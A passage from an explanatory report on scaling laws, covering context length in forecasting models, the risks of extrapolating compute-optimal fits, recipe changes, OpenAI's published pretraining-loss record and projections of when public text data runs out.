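Leaving out model size makes almost no difference to accuracy, and the small differences are within the uncertainty, but this doesn't mean that size has no effect. When Dai and colleagues resampled the datasets, the size coefficient b stayed positive, with a 95% interval from 0.0009 to 0.0032. At a context of 8,192 steps, this interval corresponds to a gain of 1.9% to 6.5% for ten times the parameters. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of models, because the resampling kept the same 21.

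The shape of the law is also uncertain. On held-out datasets, the chosen law had an average error of 11.8%, while four other formulas had average errors of 11.8% to 13.1%. In two of those four, the benefit of history levels off but never turns negative. There is stronger evidence that gains stop near 4,000 steps. In a check on eight models and 12 tasks with enough history for every context length, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 steps lowered the error by 3.5%, and doubling it again to 4,096 lowered it by 1.3%. Longer contexts raised the error slightly. That limit may come from how developers trained these models. Toto 2.0, for example, was trained on at most 4,096 steps at once, so a model trained on longer histories might continue to improve.

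### Why the law can't divide a training budget

In the formula, a longer horizon raises the predicted error of every model by the same percentage. It doesn't change the benefit of a larger model or the most useful context length, so under this law the best model for a 48-step forecast is also the best for a 720-step forecast.

Dai and colleagues tested versions in which the horizon could interact with model size, context or both, and found comparable errors on held-out datasets. This is weak evidence that the interactions are absent. Suppose a tenfold larger model lowered the error by 2% at 48 steps and by 5% at 720. That difference would matter to a planner but would be hard to detect in data that the law fits only to within 10%. Averaging over 23 tasks could also hide interactions that go in opposite directions on different series. The differences between the Toto 2.0 models on synthetic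 signals appeared at 2,048 steps and beyond, well outside the range of the law.

The formula also leaves out training data and compute, so using it as a budget rule would lead to the largest possible model with almost no training. Its size coefficient combines the effect of size with the effects of whatever else differed between the models in a family, such as the amount of training data.

The law is better suited to dividing the compute for serving a finished model. That compute is roughly proportional to N × T when the history is much longer than the forecast and attention adds little. Setting the benefit of a 1% larger model equal to that of a 1% longer context gives

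ln T = (g + b · ln N) / (2q + b)

For a model with 100 million parameters, this is about 3,000 steps of history. If the context is shorter than that, extra serving compute should first go toward lengthening the history. A horizon of 720 steps raises the figure only to about 3,200, because the model must process the forecast patches however long the history is.

Users with enough of their own data may gain more from fine-tuning than from choosing a larger model. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned TimesFM 2.5, which has about 200 million active parameters, separately on each task at a horizon of 96 steps. This lowered the average error by 15%, while their law gives a 9% reduction from the smallest Toto 2.0 model to the largest at a context of 4,096 steps.

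To find the split for a given horizon, a developer could reuse the runs from an ordinary scaling study, which trains models of several sizes at each compute budget. The developer can score these models again at the required horizon and use the errors to find the best size at each budget. This takes forecasts but no further training. The decoding method has to match the one users will run, since switching from a single pass to blocks changes how errors build up. If the best size is the same as for next-step loss, the horizon has not changed the split over the tested range. Kiefer and colleagues came close to this experiment, but they report how error falls with compute at each horizon, not which model size is best.

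## How far beyond the measured runs can a scaling law be trusted?

Developers fit scaling laws to runs small enough to repeat, then use them to plan a run they may do only once. The extrapolation distance is how far the planned run lies beyond the largest run in the fit, usually given as a ratio of compute. Meta used experiments of up to 10^22 operations to choose the size of Llama 3's largest model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, or 3,800 times as many.

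The scaling curves published in 2024 for forecasting models stop at about 100 million parameters. A developer who used them to plan a model the size of the largest Toto 2.0, which has 2.5 billion parameters, would be extrapolating 25-fold in model size, whether the model was meant to predict the next hour or the next month.

A run can also be within the measured range of compute but outside the measured range of another variable. A small model trained on a very large number of tokens may use less compute than the larger measured runs but have far more tokens per parameter than any measured run.

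### How an error in the exponent grows

Suppose a developer estimates that the best model size grows as C^0.61, when the true exponent is 0.51. An error of 0.1 is realistic, since the best estimate from Qin and colleagues' runs differs by about that much from the corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. If the developer's law gives the right size at the largest measured run, then at M times that run's compute it gives a model that is too large by a factor of M^0.1. The last column shows how much compute this wastes, calculated with the corrected additive law.

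| Distance in compute | Model too large by a factor of | Tokens per parameter too low by a factor of | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 26% |

The wasted compute grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. This kind of error therefore poses almost no risk in a tenfold extrapolation and is tolerable even in a thousandfold one. But errors compound, so if the recommended model was already twice the optimal size at the edge of the measured range, it would be four times the optimal size after a thousandfold extrapolation, and about half the compute would be wasted.

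### What held-out tests show

The table assumes that the formula is right and only an exponent is wrong. To test the formula itself, researchers leave the largest runs out of the fit and try to predict their results. The published tests extrapolate much less far than developers do in practice.

| Runs used for fitting | Runs predicted | Distance | Average error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
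| Farseer, models under 4.5 billion parameters | 7 runs, 2.3 billion to 25 billion parameters | Up to more than 5 times in model size | 2.5% (additive), 2.3% (Skaling) |
| SK-Grid, models under 2.8 billion parameters | 3 runs, 5.8 billion to 10.8 billion parameters | At least 10 times in compute | 5.2% (additive), 0.7% (Skaling) |
| Compute-Data law, models of 14 million and 30 million parameters | Runs with 60 million to 600 million parameters | 2 to 20 times in model size | About 8% |

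Even if the largest of the seven Farseer runs had both the most parameters and the most tokens, it used only about 17 times as much compute as the largest run in the main grid. A frontier run uses far more than that.

These errors look much larger when expressed in compute. Under the corrected additive law, a 0.7% error in the loss at 10^22 operations is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of about 1.3, a 2.3% error by a factor of more than two, and a 5.2% error by a factor of at least five. By this measure, Skaling gave a usable forecast for SK-Grid and a rough one for Farseer.

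Videau and colleagues ran a test closer to how developers work, in which they held out the Farseer runs with the most compute at each ratio of tokens to parameters. The Skaling law's average error was 0.60%. The additive law did worst at ratios of 10 to 40, where its error was 3.5%, compared with 1.5% at lower ratios and 1.9% at higher ones. That range includes the usual recommendation of 20, so developers can't assume that the additive law is most accurate near that ratio.

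The two laws' recommendations also diverge quickly. One order of magnitude beyond the Farseer runs, their recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ about tenfold, so their model sizes differ threefold. If one law is right, following the other would waste more than a third of the compute.

Bryant and Liu tested older formulas on five published sets of language-model runs. They held out roughly the top 10% of each set by compute and predicted it from the smaller runs. One set, by Gadre and colleagues, includes runs with up to about 640 tokens per parameter.

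| Published runs | Error of additive law | Error of Muennighoff's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Gadre and colleagues | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Porian and colleagues | 9.8% | 8.3% |

The same formula's error is four times as large on some sets of runs as on others, so a good result on one group's runs is weak evidence that it will be accurate on another's. A formula's accuracy also depends on which runs are fitted. When Bryant and Liu resampled the fitted runs from Porian and colleagues, the error of Muennighoff's formula ranged from 2.3% to 12.5%. Bryant and Liu's own law had the lowest error on all five sets, and in 16 of 18 tests overall, but these are again short extrapolations, because the held-out runs are the largest that each group had already trained.

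### Advice for models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters

Qin and colleagues base the Compute-Data law on models of up to 600 million parameters, but they also give advice for much larger ones. They recommend about four epochs for models of 3 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, and they expect paraphrasing to be ineffective at 7 billion parameters or more. These sizes are 5 and about 12 times that of their largest model.

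Extrapolating that far isn't reckless if we consider only model size, since the held-out test covered a 20-fold range of sizes. But the error in that test was 0.079 in log loss, compared with 0.048 on the runs used for fitting. An error that large is a problem for a planner who wants to know whether a few more passes over the data will lower the loss by one or two percent.

The confidence intervals make extrapolation look safer than it is. For paraphrasing, the exponent relating the ceiling on useful data to model size is −1.30, with a narrow 95% interval of −1.35 to −1.26. But that interval comes from resampling the same small runs, which can't show whether the power law still holds at 7 billion parameters or with a better paraphraser.

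The few direct checks at these sizes suggest that the law is too pessimistic. One tested rewriting with a 3-billion-parameter model, and another tested repetition with an 8.7-billion-parameter model. Both used different data and recipes from Qin and colleagues', so they don't refute the law within its own range, but they are a good reason to try repetition or rewriting on a large model before ruling either out.

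### A law belongs to one recipe

Bryant and Liu state that a fit holds for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe, which includes the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, regularization and batch size. Changing any of these can change the constants. When one does change, whether the planned run still follows the fitted curve matters more than how far its compute exceeds that of the measured runs.

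Recipes have changed a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of a model recipe and a public dataset from the years 2019 to 2025. Their recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and their datasets from a collection of about 9 billion tokens to heavily filtered scrapes of the whole web. At 10^19 operations, the newer data were worth 12 times as much compute and the newer model recipes 3.7 times as much. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to roughly 44-fold. A law fitted to the 2019 recipe would therefore greatly overestimate the compute needed to reach a given level today, even at a distance of 1. (Patel and Han measured this with a set of fairly easy benchmarks, because models trained on different datasets can't be compared fairly on one dataset's loss.)

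An improvement doesn't always change the best split. If a new recipe makes every operation count for more, without favouring parameters or tokens, the developer can keep the old split and expect a lower loss. But suppose better filtering makes each token worth two of the old ones. In the additive law, B falls by a factor of 2^β, and the best model size for the same compute rises by a factor of

2^(β/(α+β)) ≈ 1.43

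with the corrected constants. The developer should train a model 43% larger on 30% fewer tokens, which halves the number of tokens per parameter. An architecture that gets more out of each parameter has the opposite effect.

The value of some improvements also depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate this. In his example, switching to a mixture-of-experts model is equivalent to having 1.1 times as much compute at 10^20 operations and 4 times as much at 10^25. That would make the loss curve steeper, and small pilots would understate the benefit. Patel and Han expect small pilots to overstate the benefit of data filtering, because small models have little capacity and need carefully chosen text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Relying on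 small pilots can therefore lead to the wrong training recipe as well as the wrong model size.

### OpenAI's loss record

The best public evidence on recipes at the largest scale is the set of pretraining losses that Pachocki published for OpenAI on 22 November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's held-out code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

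Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A planner who extended the first line by nine months would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, but the second line gives a fall of 0.12.

One scaling law with steadily growing compute can't produce such a bend. If compute grows by the same factor g every year, the yearly fall in loss is approximately

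γ · ln(g) · (L − E)

The fall in loss shrinks as the loss approaches its floor, E. For the fall to become seven times larger, compute has to grow much faster, the training recipe has to improve, or both have to happen.

The record can't separate these causes, because it plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training compute. The unknown loss floor makes the causes even harder to separate, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's post lists it as a difficulty. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 at the old rate of return, with γ = 0.178 borrowed from the corrected law for web text, would take 2.7 times as much compute if the floor is zero, 7 times if it is 0.4, and 41 times if it is 0.6. More compute alone could therefore explain the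 whole fall if the floor is low, but a change of recipe probably caused much of it if the floor is high.

The seven-fold figure also depends on an unusually flat stretch before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If gw is right, the company was catching up with an older trend, and the new slope may not last.

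Measurement may also explain part of the shape. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has a loss per token about 11% higher, which could hide real progress after GPT-4. This tokenizer change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is also small. Kaplan showed on 4 December that Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen over time too, but the two companies' values are hard to compare because their tokenizers and test data differ.

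A loss forecast made from 2025 runs may be far too pessimistic for a 2026 recipe. The effect on the best split between parameters and tokens is unknown, because a curve of loss by date doesn't show whether the new recipes get more out of parameters or out of tokens. A developer who has changed recipe needs new small runs at several token-to-parameter ratios before reusing the old ratio.

### When does text run out?

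A planner looking several years ahead also has to ask whether there will be enough data. If the number of tokens per parameter stays at a fixed value q, then N = D/q and

C = 6 × D² / q

so the tokens needed grow as the square root of compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models had grown four to five times a year. At 4.5-fold growth, the need for tokens roughly doubles every year.

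Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are 300 trillion tokens of public text. If we set D, the number of training tokens, to that estimate, we get the compute at which one run would use all of the text. The dates below start from Llama 3's largest model, which Meta released in July 2024.

| Tokens per active parameter | Compute needed to use 300 trillion tokens | Date at 4.5-fold growth a year | Date at 3-fold growth a year |
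|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 200 | 2.7 × 10^27 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 2,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |

The first row is close to an upper limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run on 300 trillion tokens would produce a model with 15 trillion active parameters, which few developers would want to serve. Patel and Han write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained by the usual standard, to save compute when they are used. The last row covers this case, and there the limit has already passed. Developers who train that way must already be relying on repeated, synthetic or private data, or using fewer tokens per parameter in their largest models.

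Multiplying the useful stock by m raises the compute at which it runs out by m², so the date moves by

2 × ln(m) / ln(g) years

At 4.5-fold growth, each doubling of the stock delays the date by about 11 months. Villalobos and colleagues give a 90% interval for the stock of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, which moves the date by about a year and a half in either direction.

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for training on good text more than once, so a planner who multiplies it by four to account for four epochs counts the benefit of repetition twice. If the unique stock is 80 trillion tokens, repetition can make it worth at most 16 times as much under Muennighoff's formula, which would delay the limit by up to 3.7 years compared with a single pass. Under the Compute-Data law, repetition can make it worth at most 1.1 times as much, a delay of about seven weeks. Neither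 figure deserves much trust. For the Compute-Data law, 80 trillion tokens is more than 2,000 times the size of the largest corpus used in the fit.

The effect of synthetic data is just as uncertain. If rewriting made public text twice as useful for training, it would delay the limit by 11 months, and a tenfold gain would delay it by three years. Patel and Han report that the leading companies use synthetic data widely, but they did not test how far it can extend a corpus without harming the model, which they call a crucial question. Generating the text also takes compute that the formula does not include.

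Most developers will reach the limit of their own data long before the public stock runs out. A team with 10 billion unique tokens and no way to get more can use them all in one compute-optimal pass with 3 × 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model.
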